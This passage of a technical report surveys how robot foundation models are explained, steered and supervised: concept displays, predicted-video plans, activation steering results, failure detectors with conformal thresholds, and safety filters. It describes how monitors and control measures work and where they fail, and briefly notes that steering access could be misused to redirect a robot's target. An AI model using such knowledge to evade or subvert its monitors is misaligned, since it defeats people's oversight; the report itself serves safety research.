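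In another incident, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed it had accounted for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup system had braked each time. The driver became more careful around cyclists before anyone had worked out the cause.

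Tomov, one of the system's developers, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist incident is a counterexample, since the backup system braked the car. The guarantee covers only the planner. A robot arm with a separate collision stop would need the same qualification.

The concepts may also explain only part of what the planner does. MIT News describes a known problem with models of this type, *information leakage*, in which a model that is supposed to rely on named concepts also uses other things it has learned. This could happen in CW-Net if small differences in a concept's value, say between 0.31 and 0.34, carried other information that the last stage had learned to use. The driver would see "close to cyclist: low" in both cases. An engineer could look for this by rounding every value to a few levels and checking whether the car drives worse.

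For the arm and the bowl, such a layer would need a list of concepts sufficient for the movement. "Near the bowl" and "bowl grasped" are easy to list, but the angle at which two fingers should meet the rim has no name. A network that has to generate the movement needs such details more than a planner that chooses among ready-made paths.

### Whether explanations help people predict

Kenny and colleagues tested this directly for the version of their work in *Nature*. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 participants who passed attention checks. The larger study compared the concepts with a display of speed and steering. This is a good control because people may watch the road more closely whenever the screen shows something extra. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during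 surprising events.

These results come from people at a computer. A person was driving when the team made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so nobody had to take over from the planner in time. On the track, drivers needed a while to interpret the probabilities, and a display that takes attention away from the road adds a risk. Whether CW-Net would prevent any crashes is unknown.

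Explanations can improve people's predictions on average and still make them too trusting. In the cyclist incident, the explanation rightly lowered the driver's trust. But CW-Net misclassifies some scenes, so the display could have wrongly read "close to cyclist: high", which would have confirmed what the driver already believed. To measure this danger, an experimenter would have to include wrong explanations on purpose and count how often people follow them when the footage alone would have led them to the right answer. Fluent text may do worse on such a test than a row of numbers, because readers can see when a probability is low, while a verbaliser writes a confident sentence either way.

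### Whether a predicted video is a plan

World-action models show a person a video of the bowl arriving on the plate before the arm has moved. This looks more informative than any sentence, but the video may be only a forecast and not the robot's plan. A plan here means a representation of the future that the policy uses to choose its action, so that a different representation would have led to a different action. A forecast can be correct without playing that role. For example, someone watching a familiar robot can correctly forecast that the bowl will end up on the plate without having any effect on the arm.

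In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a humanoid robot's world-action model often generated a plausible video of the task while the arm made the wrong movement. They call this the *action-grounding gap*.

The model's construction explains part of this. A video network with 2 billion parameters predicts the future, and an action network with 500 million generates the movement from the video network's activations. To generate movements quickly, the model runs the video network only once per call, starting from pure noise, and the action network uses the activations from that pass. A finished video needs many more rounds of denoising. The frames a person watches are therefore a separate output of the video network, and the arm never uses them.

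To find out what the action network uses, Qiu and colleagues first mapped its attention. When the instruction was to put a banana in a box, much of the attention went to the robot's motionless left hand and the table, and too little went to the place where the right hand would meet the banana. Attention to a location doesn't prove that the location affects the movement, so they also replaced the video network's activations with zeros or an average value, one location at a time, and measured how much the movement changed. In one example, the most influential location was on a person standing in the background.

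Their figures across many samples are less dramatic. For each sample they computed

R = change in action after disturbing the contact region / change after disturbing background

Replacing the activations with average values gave an R of 8.41, so the place of contact mattered about eight times as much as the background. Replacing them with zeros gave 1.95, and shuffling them gave 0.99. How strongly the background interferes evidently depends on the kind of disturbance. The heatmap with the person in it is scaled so that some location is always brightest.

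The remedy gives stronger evidence that the problem was in the activations rather than the forecast. The team trained one layer of the video network to match more closely the representations of DINOv2, a vision network that groups objects and surfaces more cleanly. Success in familiar conditions rose from 34% to 80%. Both versions could generate plausible videos of the hand moving to the correct object, so an overseer with only the videos would have had little reason to expect such different results. R rose by much less, from 8.41 to 10.31, so better vision in general may explain more of the gain than a better focus on the place of contact.

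The failures were mostly near misses, in which the hand closed beside the object. The video was a fair guide to which object the robot would reach for, but a poor guide to whether its fingers would land on it. The identity of objects and the layout of the scene are the easiest information to show a person, but they were not enough to control a hand. When the action network received only the improved layer, which holds this information, the robot never succeeded in opening a steamer and moving a bun.

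To test whether one of these models has a plan, an engineer could edit its forecast. If the engineer replaced the predicted frames with ones in which the bowl lands in a basket, a policy that plans with those frames should carry the bowl to the basket. This test can work in the imagine-then-execute design, where the arm follows the frames, but Qiu and colleagues' model would have no predicted frames to edit before the arm moved.

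### Robots that no longer generate the video

The finished video often plays no part in the robot's movement, so developers have begun to leave it out. Fast-WAM (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts video only during training. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (Jo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fast-WAM succeeded in 97.6% of the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 98.5% for LingBot-VA, which still generates frames on the robot. On a harder set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, Fast-WAM's success rate was only 44.4%, compared with 67.1% for Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images along with its actions.

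Despite that gap, the robot seems to need only a video model's information about the future, not the generated pictures. Jo and colleagues built a model, DreamFree, that also generates no video and scored 71.7% on the kitchen tasks. In training, its network receives only the current picture and learns to predict the activations that a frozen video model computes from the current and future frames together. On the robot, it runs in a single pass and makes 11 decisions a second. That is 17.8 times as fast as a video-generating model of the same size, which implies that the slower model takes about 1.6 seconds per decision.

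DreamFree's activations contain information about the future. A small network trained on them predicted the demonstrated actions almost as accurately as one given the video model's activations for the real future frames. A person looking at the robot doesn't see this information, because the developers discard the video model, DreamFree's teacher, before deployment.

*ACROSSWAM1.0* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) describes a model that predicts a visual subgoal, a set of numbers representing how each patch of the scene should look about a second later. The model's action network uses this subgoal. The developers also trained a separate decoder that turns such numbers into an ordinary image for people to look at, and it has no influence on the robot. They run the decoder on both the predicted states and the states that actually followed. This is a useful precaution because if the decoder blurs every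 bowl, it blurs both images, and any remaining difference comes from the prediction.

The demonstration predicts 33 steps in a row, each from the one before, while the robot computes its subgoal in one pass. The images are therefore more evidence of what the prediction network has learned than a record of the subgoal behind a particular movement. Decoding the subgoal each time the robot computes one would bring the picture closer to a plan, because this robot's action network uses the subgoal that the picture would be made from.

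### Drawing the movement in the image

In *Action Images*, Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) go further and use the picture itself as the command. They share the concern that a model can generate convincing frames and still fail to act in a new place. Their model generates video of the scene together with video of the intended movement, each from several camera positions.

In the movement video, three soft coloured spots mark the gripper. The red spot marks its position, and the green and blue spots lie a short distance away in fixed directions relative to the gripper, so the three together show how it is turned. The brightness of the blue background shows how far the gripper is open. To recover the command from the picture, software finds the centre of each spot in one view, follows a line from that camera through the centre, and picks the point on the line that best matches the spot in another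 view.

The robot uses the picture itself, so this is not a translation in the strict sense, and the picture passes the dependence test. If somebody moved the red spot ten centimetres to the right, the gripper's target would move there too. There is no separate action network between the picture and the gripper. Zhen and colleagues report that, without task-specific training, their model succeeded more often than the others they tested.

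The picture can still mislead in one situation. The centre of a spot is a weighted average over the image:

centre = Σ (brightness × pixel position) / Σ brightness

If the model has not committed to passing a glass on the left or the right, it may draw two faint spots, for example at columns 40 and 80. Averaging their positions gives column 60, where there is no spot and where the glass may be. A monitoring program could detect this by checking that each colour forms a single spot.

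The robot also has to finish the picture before it has a command, a delay that Fast-WAM and DreamFree avoid. But a person or a program can compare the drawn path with the position of the glass before the motors start. An ordinary action chunk also contains this path, but as 350 numbers.

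## Changing a robot's behaviour by editing its internal state

Suppose an engineer wants the robot arm to lift the black bowl higher, so that it clears a glass on the way to the plate. The engineer could change the policy's input by adding "lift it high" to the instruction, or change its weights by retraining it on demonstrations with higher lifts. The engineer could also change its output with a program between the policy and the motors that replaces any command that would take the gripper too low.

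Steering edits a model's activations while it runs, without changing the instruction or the weights, or directly changing the motor commands. In the simplest version, software adds the same list of numbers to one layer's activations each time the model is called. Later layers still process the camera images, so a steered arm can in principle lift a bowl higher and still find the plate. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy chooses the edits from moment to moment but never sends or corrects motor commands itself.

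Some researchers also use "steering" to mean changing the instruction. *ReSteer* (2026) tested this kind of steering on three VLAs that each succeeded on over 90% of ordinary LIBERO-Goal tasks. None switched reliably when the instruction changed halfway through a task, which is one reason to look for other ways to control a robot's behaviour.

### What a successful edit proves

A probe alone cannot show that a direction in the robot's activations affects the height of its arm. But if adding that direction to the activations raises the arm, and adding a random direction of the same size does not, then the direction does affect height.

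The result does not show that the policy normally sets the arm's height this way, since an edit can change behaviour through a mechanism the policy doesn't normally use. This also may not be the only direction that controls height. The effect may disappear in a new scene, where the later layers receive different images along with the edit. An arm that rises may also drop the bowl, so a test of steering has to measure task success as well as height.

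### Directions that match words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to steer VLAs through their internal representations. They used the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ m_i(x) v_i

The vectors v_i are part of the model's weights, and the input x determines only the strengths m_i. Each v_i has the same format as the model's final output, so researchers can calculate which words it makes more likely. One vector in PaliGemma, for example, makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. Vectors with a recognisable theme were about as common after robot training as before, although the trained robot model outputs only movements.

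The method has three steps:

1. List the words that each vector favours most.
2. Group vectors with a common theme, such as "fast" or "up", by hand or with an automatic search for similar meanings.
3. While the robot runs, set the strengths m_i of the whole group to a constant, whatever the input.

In simulation, the team steered OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, using groups of 10 or 20 vectors. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. Standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the difference was large in some settings and close to zero in at least one. Activating "up" vectors in the late layers moved the gripper about as far along the measured axis as activating them in all layers (0.086 against 0.098), while activating them in only the early layers had almost no effect (0.007).

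For a physical test, the team trained π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, on a UR5 arm. They varied the height and speed of their demonstrations without mentioning this in the instructions. Steering with the "low" group produced the lowest paths as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and steering with the "slow" group produced the slowest movements with a toy seal. Steering with the "high" and "fast" groups gave nearly the same results as no steering. Random vectors had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than steering.

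The speed result is weaker than the height result, because the arm made only the unsteered movements while software recorded what the steered model would have done. The test shows that steering changed the next proposed movement, but not that a slowed arm could finish the task. Häon and colleagues also warn that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can differ between models and tasks.

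### How strong the edit should be

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured how constant steering affects task success. At the strongest setting, OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO fell from 71.37% to 27.37% when they steered for height, and to 1.8% when they steered for speed. In one example, the arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave. The strong height steering was meant to raise the arm, but the gripper's average height was slightly lower than normal in all four groups of tasks.

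Their remedy is to adjust the strength α as the robot moves. With e_t as the gap between the target height and the actual height at time t, one version uses

α_t = K_P e_t + K_I Σ e + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1})

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Another version learns the strengths separately for each task, using rewards for both steering and success.

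Average success then stayed between 71% and 76%. But the gripper's average height and speed on LIBERO also stayed within 4% of normal, so the controllers kept success high largely by steering very little. Results were better on simulated tasks from another collection, BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres a second and success from 40% to 48.9%. Constant steering raised the speed there to 25.2 centimetres a second, but success fell to 14.9%.

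### The smallest edit that reaches a target

A probe can also determine the size of the edit. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first train a linear probe to read some property, such as the gripper's vertical movement:

reading = w · h + b

Here h is averaged over all tokens. If the reading is outside a target range, their controller adds the shortest list of numbers u that brings it to the edge of the range:

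u = (target − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

For example, suppose a network has two activations, with w = (3, 4), b = 0, a current reading of 2 and a target of 12. The squared length of w is 9 + 16 = 25, so the edit is u = 10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (1.2, 1.6). This adds 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10 to the reading, bringing it to 12. It is the shortest edit that does so, with a length of 2. Changing only the first activation would require an edit of length 3.33. Any part of an edit at right angles to w changes the activations without affecting the reading, so it disturbs the network unnecessarily. If the reading is already in range, the controller makes no edit.

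The mathematics guarantees the value read from the robot's internal state, but not the robot's behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues call a property *observable* at a layer if one fixed rule reads it correctly for every input, and *controllable* if one fixed editing rule brings the behaviour into the target range for every input. A property can be observable without being controllable, and vice versa. Real robots meet these definitions only approximately, so the researchers report how often the edit worked.

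They tested it on π0.5 and compared it with the unsteered policy, reworded instructions and the word-matched vectors. The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which the robot did what the researchers preferred. They ran the wine bottle task in simulation, with 100 rollouts per method, and the other tasks on a physical arm, with 50 per method.

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Word-matched vectors | Smallest edit |
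|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The edit added about 1% to the computing time. Even with a score of 50 out of 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, which would be too high for plastic in an oven. The team also fitted the readings to the unsteered robot's rollouts, so the results are weak evidence of how the edit would work in a kitchen the robot has never seen. In the last two tasks, they counted only whether the arm picked up the right object, not whether it completed the job.

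Steering was less necessary when the goal was a simple limit on movement. The team asked π0.5 to keep its lift below 10 centimetres, or above 20. Steering improved compliance substantially, whereas drawing 100 candidate movements and picking the best met the limit less than 10% of the time. But correcting the commanded motion also worked well. Steering is more useful for choosing which part of a mug to hold, which is much harder to write as a limit on motor commands.

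Whenever the controller runs, it forces its own reading into range, so an overseer can't use that reading to check whether the robot complied. The overseer needs a camera or a separate probe for that.

### Steering towards success

Height and grasp are properties that somebody chose in advance. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, a method published in October, instead look for whatever distinguishes successful rollouts from failed ones:

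1. They record up to 10 successes and 10 failures of π0.5 on one task.
2. They label a failed rollout as failing from the moment the gripper leaves the region that the successful ones passed through.
3. For each layer and each action in the chunk, they train a linear classifier to recognise failure from the action expert's activations.
4. In each layer, they pick the action whose classifier works best on held-out rollouts, and add a multiple of that classifier's weights to its activations in the last round of denoising.

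On 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed backgrounds or swapped objects, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Using a random direction instead gave 44.0%. Drawing 16 movements and choosing the most promising one gave 58.6% and took about eight times as long. On a physical robot, the number of successes in 50 attempts rose from 12 to 22 for removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 for unplugging a USB connector.

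Performance improved on 12 of the 15 tasks. Success at putting the bowl on the plate rose from 32.7% to 96.7% with a new background, but fell from 70.0% to 66.7% with swapped objects. The team had to find the right edit strength for each task by trial, running 20 rollouts at each of five strengths.

Lei and colleagues also chose by trial whether to add or subtract the classifier's weights. They added them in six of the 15 simulated tasks and both physical ones, which is surprising because the weights point towards failure. Adding them raised success at putting milk in a basket from 19.3% to 72.7%. This improvement doesn't establish what the edit changed, but the team suggests that the direction encodes some quantity that a task can have too much or too little of. Clamping named features in π0.5's action expert also moved the arm the wrong way, as described earlier, so reversed effects may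 be common in that part of the model.

Directions did not always transfer between versions of a task. In the bowl task, a direction learned with a new background raised success with swapped objects from 62% to 86%. But a direction learned from a version where the robot confused alphabet soup with butter lowered success in a version where it confused the soup with salad dressing.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) also pulls activations towards those seen in successful rollouts. In steered rollouts that still failed, the activations moved only part of the way towards those values or returned to the path typical of failed rollouts.

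### World-action models

In July 2026, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues steered three world-action models to cope with a turned camera, a different starting position of the gripper, or noise in the picture (*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*). They recorded activations for normal and disturbed versions of the same input and used the difference between them as the steering direction.

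The simplest edit adds the average difference at a fixed strength. Their own method treats the layers as steps in a control problem. It chooses edits that keep down a total cost, which in simplified form is

Σ (q × error² + r × edit²)

where the error is the distance from the normal value along the direction, and q and r set how much errors and edits cost. Small changes pass through the layers almost linearly, so software can predict how an edit at one layer will affect the next and calculate the best sequence. The table gives average success rates in percent.

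| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed edit | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | Gripper position | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | Noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
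| LingBot-VA | Noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The gains against noise are large, but on LingBot-VA, optimal control made no clear difference and the fixed edit made performance considerably worse under noise. Hong and colleagues had predicted this from the activations, because normal and disturbed inputs formed separate groups in the other two models but overlapped in LingBot-VA. An engineer could run the same check before trying to steer a new model. LingBot-VA stood out earlier in this report for its predictive features, so a model can represent the future well and still be hard to steer.

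### Features with several dimensions

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, so it has to split a quantity that varies in three dimensions, such as the gripper's position, among many features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), from October, groups directions into blocks, usually of three, that switch on and off together. The overall size of a block's numbers measures how strongly the feature is present, and their proportions show which version is present, such as which position.

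The researchers told a robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and edited the activations at the noun in the instruction to make it choose a different object. They tested three pairs of objects in both directions, changing the positions of the objects and the basket for each of 60 trials. With edits using blocks, the robot went for the other object in every trial and finished the task in 93.3% of them, using 2.3 features on average. With edits using ordinary features from an autoencoder trained on the same data, it went for the other object in 88.3% of trials and finished the task in 75.0%.

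Here the edited features made the arm go to an object wherever it was, so by the behavioural definition they selected a goal rather than a stored movement, at least for these objects on this table. The earlier edits that selected a task could not distinguish between the two.

However, editing the noun's activations is close to rewriting the noun. The team also edited where the network perceives each object and the position it reaches for, but tested only whether the first predicted movement changed. Software would have to track the objects as they move through the image to steer a whole rollout this way. Blocks also did not always outperform ordinary features. When the team edited the image tokens, ordinary features reproduced 97.3% of the effect of swapping in the other object's activations, compared with 84.6% for blocks.

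The team also used a feature to decide what a robot should learn. One block in π0.5 was active while the robot recovered from failed grasps, so they retrained the model while ignoring the 1.38% of training tokens in which that block was most active. When an experimenter closed the gripper too early, the new policy took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, up from 3.1 seconds before retraining. It still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Because the model was retrained, the change lasts without any edits while the robot runs.

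### What an overseer would want to steer

Researchers have steered speed, height, grasp, choice of object and overall success. None of these experiments tested whether the robot is careful near people, stops when told to or stays within its task, though an overseer would care more about these.

In most of the successes, the robot already showed the desired behaviour some of the time. Before steering, π0.5 took the mug by its handle in 14% of rollouts and chose the banana in 52%. Lei and colleagues picked tasks on which the policy already succeeded between roughly 10% and 85% of the time, because their method needs examples of both success and failure. Steering could slow the UR5 arm, whose demonstrations had included slow movements. So steering seems to work mainly by making a policy's existing behaviours more frequent, and a policy may have no existing habit of moving cautiously around a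 person's hand.

To make a robot arm more cautious, an engineer would need rollouts in which it keeps its distance from a dummy hand and others in which it doesn't. They could fit a direction in the robot's internal state that separates the two sets, then test in new scenes whether shifting the state along it makes the arm more cautious. They would also have to check that the arm still does its work when nobody is there, since an arm that had become slow or stuck would look cautious too.

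Timing matters when stopping a robot because, as Buurmeijer and colleagues point out, an edit cannot undo a choice the robot has already carried out. Cutting the motors halts an arm without steering, but steering would matter for stopping well, for instance by making the robot set the bowl down first. Limits on the task are harder still to impose, because they apply to whole rollouts and no study has yet found a feature that represents an aim over that length of time.

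The most relevant positive result is that an edit can make a navigation robot reason more often, although the reasoning may not be faithful. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studied a model that sometimes reasons before it acts. Unfamiliar images cut the frequency of reasoning from 12% to 3%. Adding a direction to the model's internal state at increasing strengths raised it to 20%, 55%, 90% and finally 100%, while random directions never raised it above 3%. A direction found in simulation also helped a real robot recover from failures, but an operator had to notice the failure before switching the edit on.

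### Steering as a safety tool

Steering is cheap and quick, leaves the weights alone, and can act before the arm moves. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, use it directly for safety. They find a direction for each of a list of concepts, such as "gasoline" or "knife", and a language model gives each concept a danger weight w_i between 0 and 1. While the robot runs, software estimates the strength z_i of each concept and adds up

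s = Σ w_i |z_i|

If s exceeds 0.85, the software reduces the eight most dangerous concepts to 40% of their strength. With this edit, π0.5 carried out hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, in 9.1% of attempts, down from 86.3%. Success on harmless tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.9%. A safety prompt lowered the rate for hazardous instructions only to 44.5% and reduced success on harmless tasks by about ten percentage points.

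The score reacts to a dangerous object, whatever the robot is doing with it. One of the sentences that define "gasoline" asks the robot to move the can away from a heater, and the filter could also weaken that helpful action. A low rate of completed hazards also does not show what the arm did instead, which matters if it was holding the can. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only listed hazards, not perception failures or unexpected contact.

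No steering method guarantees how the robot will behave. Buurmeijer and colleagues say this about their own method and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's output, which can enforce hard limits. Damage to other skills is also easy to miss, because most of these studies measured success only on the task the steering targeted. For example, an edit that makes the arm hold mugs by the handle might make it worse at opening drawers.

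Directions are also specific to one model. Retraining can change what they mean, so they need to be tested again after each update. The results for LingBot-VA show that a method can fail on a different architecture.

Finally, this method requires the ability to read and change the activations while the robot runs. The developer can do this, as can anyone who runs a model with published weights. A hospital or regulator that has only the finished robot cannot, unless the developer provides access. That access would need protection, since someone could also use it to give the robot the wrong target, such as "fork" instead of "banana".

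## Supervising a robot whose reasons cannot be read

A hospital that cannot read its robot arm's activations still has to make sure that the arm doesn't knock a glass off the table while it carries the black bowl to the plate. Supervision of this kind involves four jobs, and they require different amounts of understanding:

- *Detecting* trouble means recognising during a rollout that the robot is failing or about to fail.
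- *Preventing* a bad action means blocking or changing a movement after the policy has proposed it, but before the motors carry it out.
- *Stopping* means bringing the robot into a state in which it can stay without hurting anyone.
- *Explaining* means working out afterwards what caused the outcome.

An alarm that sounds when a glass hits the floor detects the accident too late to prevent it. A program that keeps the robot's arm away from the glass prevents the accident, but doesn't reveal why the arm was moving toward the glass.

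The right safeguard depends on the cause of the harm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts a gripper that crushes a cup with one that closes where the cup used to be. Both may break the cup, but limiting the force helps only with the first, and checking the age of the camera data helps only with the second. The survey also warns that completing a task does not show that a robot is safe, since an arm can deliver a bowl and still knock over a glass.

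### Detecting failure during a task

One way to detect failure is to watch the robot from outside. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that watches raw video for spills, slips and misalignments. This method doesn't need access to the policy's activations, but a camera shows a slip only once it has started.

Other detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the policy's output. If the policy writes its movements as tokens, software can check the probability it assigned to each token. The software can also sample several movements for the same picture and measure how much they vary, or compare two successive action chunks where they overlap. If one chunk steers the robot to the left of a glass and the next steers it to the right, something may be wrong.

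*SAFE* (2025) compared these signals with detectors that use activations. The team wanted one detector for many tasks, because nobody can collect failures in advance for every instruction a general robot may receive. They therefore tested the detectors on tasks left out of training. The table gives the best average AUROC for each kind of detector on unseen simulated tasks. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

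| Evidence | AUROC | Extra work while the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output tokens | 0.62 | Almost none |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.71 | Ten samples per call |
| Agreement between successive chunks | 0.74 | Almost none |
| Distance of activations from stored successes and failures | 0.74 | Comparison with stored examples |
| *SAFE* | 0.78 | Under 1 millisecond |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the token and chunk measures do not apply to every model. Sampling ten movements made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

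*SAFE* takes the activations e from the policy's last layer, and a small network g turns them into one number per step. The failure score is the running sum

s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)) for all steps τ up to t

where σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. If the first ten steps add 0.1 each, the score is 1. If the arm then drops the bowl and the next five steps add 0.8 each, the score rises to 5.

People label each training rollout only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. This saves work, but training then pushes the detector's score up from the first step of every failed rollout, even if the arm moved correctly until the end. The detector may therefore learn partly to recognise difficult scenes.

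An AUROC of 0.78 is useful but far from reliable. The best alternative method scored four points lower on unseen tasks and about the same on familiar ones. With π0 on LIBERO, the spread of the gripper commands detected failures slightly better than *SAFE* did. The team also tested a physical Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and *SAFE* did best there too.

To judge how early the warnings came, the researchers marked the moment when a person would have called each rollout a failure. In simulation, *SAFE* could detect many failures early in the rollout, sometimes before that moment. In two examples from the physical arm, however, the alarm sounded only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, which was still soon enough to call for help.

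MIND, the 2026 alarm built on named features, was almost perfect in simulation but much less accurate on a physical arm.

### What an alarm threshold guarantees

A detector needs a threshold as well as a score. *SAFE* sets it by conformal prediction, a method that uses past successes to limit false alarms. Software computes the average score μ_t of successful rollouts at each moment t and adds a margin h_t:

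threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t

It makes the margin wide enough that a chosen share of successful rollouts, 1 − α, stay below the threshold throughout. With α at 0.05, at most 5% of new successful rollouts should trigger an alarm.

The guarantee assumes that the new rollouts come from the same mixture of situations as the old ones. *SAFE* sets its threshold on familiar tasks but applies it to unfamiliar ones, so the guarantee does not strictly hold where a general robot most needs it. The guarantee also does not limit missed failures.

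Even a detector with a low rate of false alarms can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 96% of operations, as Apollo 2 did in the Mercedes-Benz trial. Its detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. In 1,000 operations, the detector would raise 32 correct alarms and 48 false ones, so a worker who responded to every alarm would find nothing wrong three times out of five. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, warn that a robot that asks for help too readily can overwhelm its supervisors.

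Some detectors treat anything unfamiliar as a failure. That works for a robot with one task, but a general robot meets unfamiliar tasks all the time and may do them well. Sinha and colleagues add that "unfamiliar" is hard to define for a model whose backbone was trained on much of the internet.

### Filters that correct a movement

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes a proposed action a on unchanged unless that action would lead to a forbidden state. In that case, it picks the closest action that would not:

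a_safe = the allowed action with the smallest ‖a_safe − a‖²

Engineers have to supply the current state (positions, speeds and forces), a way to predict the next state, and a set of forbidden states. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as staying out of an unsafe set of physical states.

The filter also has to rule out states from which no action can avoid a forbidden state. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.1 metres to stop. If it is heading for a glass 0.05 metres away, it can no longer stop in time. Reachability analysis finds all such states and adds them to the forbidden set.

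Control barrier functions are another way to look ahead. Let h be the distance between the gripper and a safety margin around the glass. At each step, the filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h is 6 centimetres and γ is 0.5, the gripper must still be at least 3 centimetres from the margin after the next step. When the policy proposes to move 5 centimetres towards the glass, the filter shortens the movement to 3. The arm slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the margin.

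This calculation does not use the policy's reasons, so the filter works the same way whether the arm is looking for the bowl, repeating a stored path or following an attacker's instruction. The filter does need a correct estimate of the state. If the camera system places the glass ten centimetres from its real position, the filter protects the wrong spot.

The shape of the forbidden set also affects how much useful work the robot can do. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) puts a filter around OpenVLA in simulation, next to a battery module with two exposed metal bars of opposite polarity. A metal object that touches one bar may do no harm, but one that bridges both can cause a short circuit. With d₁ and d₂ as the distances to the two bars and m as the margin, a rule for this hazard forbids states where

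d₁ < m and d₂ < m

A plain keep-out zone around each bar applies whenever the arm is near any one bar, even if it is not near another, so it also forbids many harmless approaches. The study compares rules of both types, each over its own range of margins, because the same margin can restrict the arm much more under one rule than under another.

The study also varies the fallback, which is what the arm does after the filter intervenes. Freezing might be a poor fallback if the arm is holding a metal tool just above both bars.

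### Filters in a learned state space

Some physical hazards are hard to express as distances. For example, nobody has a simple formula over joint angles that tells when soup is about to spill from a bowl. Sinha and colleagues point to filters that use a latent world model instead, such as the one Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy developed in 2025.

A latent world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts the next list, f(z, a), for any action a. A classifier ℓ(z), which learns from labelled examples, gives a negative number for failures such as a spill and a positive number otherwise. The filter then learns a value for each state:

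V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) )

V measures how far the robot stays from failure at the worst moment of the best future available to it. V is positive if some sequence of actions avoids failure, and negative if the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing. When a proposed action leads to a state with a negative or barely positive V, the filter replaces it with the action that leads to the highest V.

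This extends filtering to spills and similar accidents, but it weakens the guarantee, which now depends on a learned prediction and a learned classifier. Sinha and colleagues note that generative world models predict poorly in situations missing from their training data, and that most robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations. Such a filter may therefore be least reliable for the rare accidents it is meant to prevent. It also adds another network whose internal state has no labels.

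### Harms that depend on meaning

Suppose a robot hands a child a medicine bottle, moving slowly, gripping gently and touching nobody. If the filter's state contains only positions, speeds and forces, this handover can look the same as handing the bottle to a short adult. The filter must then block both or allow both, whatever forbidden set it uses.

Researchers have collected many hazards of this kind. Sinha and colleagues mention serving peanuts to someone allergic to them and giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of handing hot coffee to a child. The harm often comes well after the action that caused it, and nobody can list every case in advance.

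Developers therefore add models that can identify what objects are for. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in Google DeepMind's robots, can refuse a request before the VLA acts on it. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands and reports impossible tasks.

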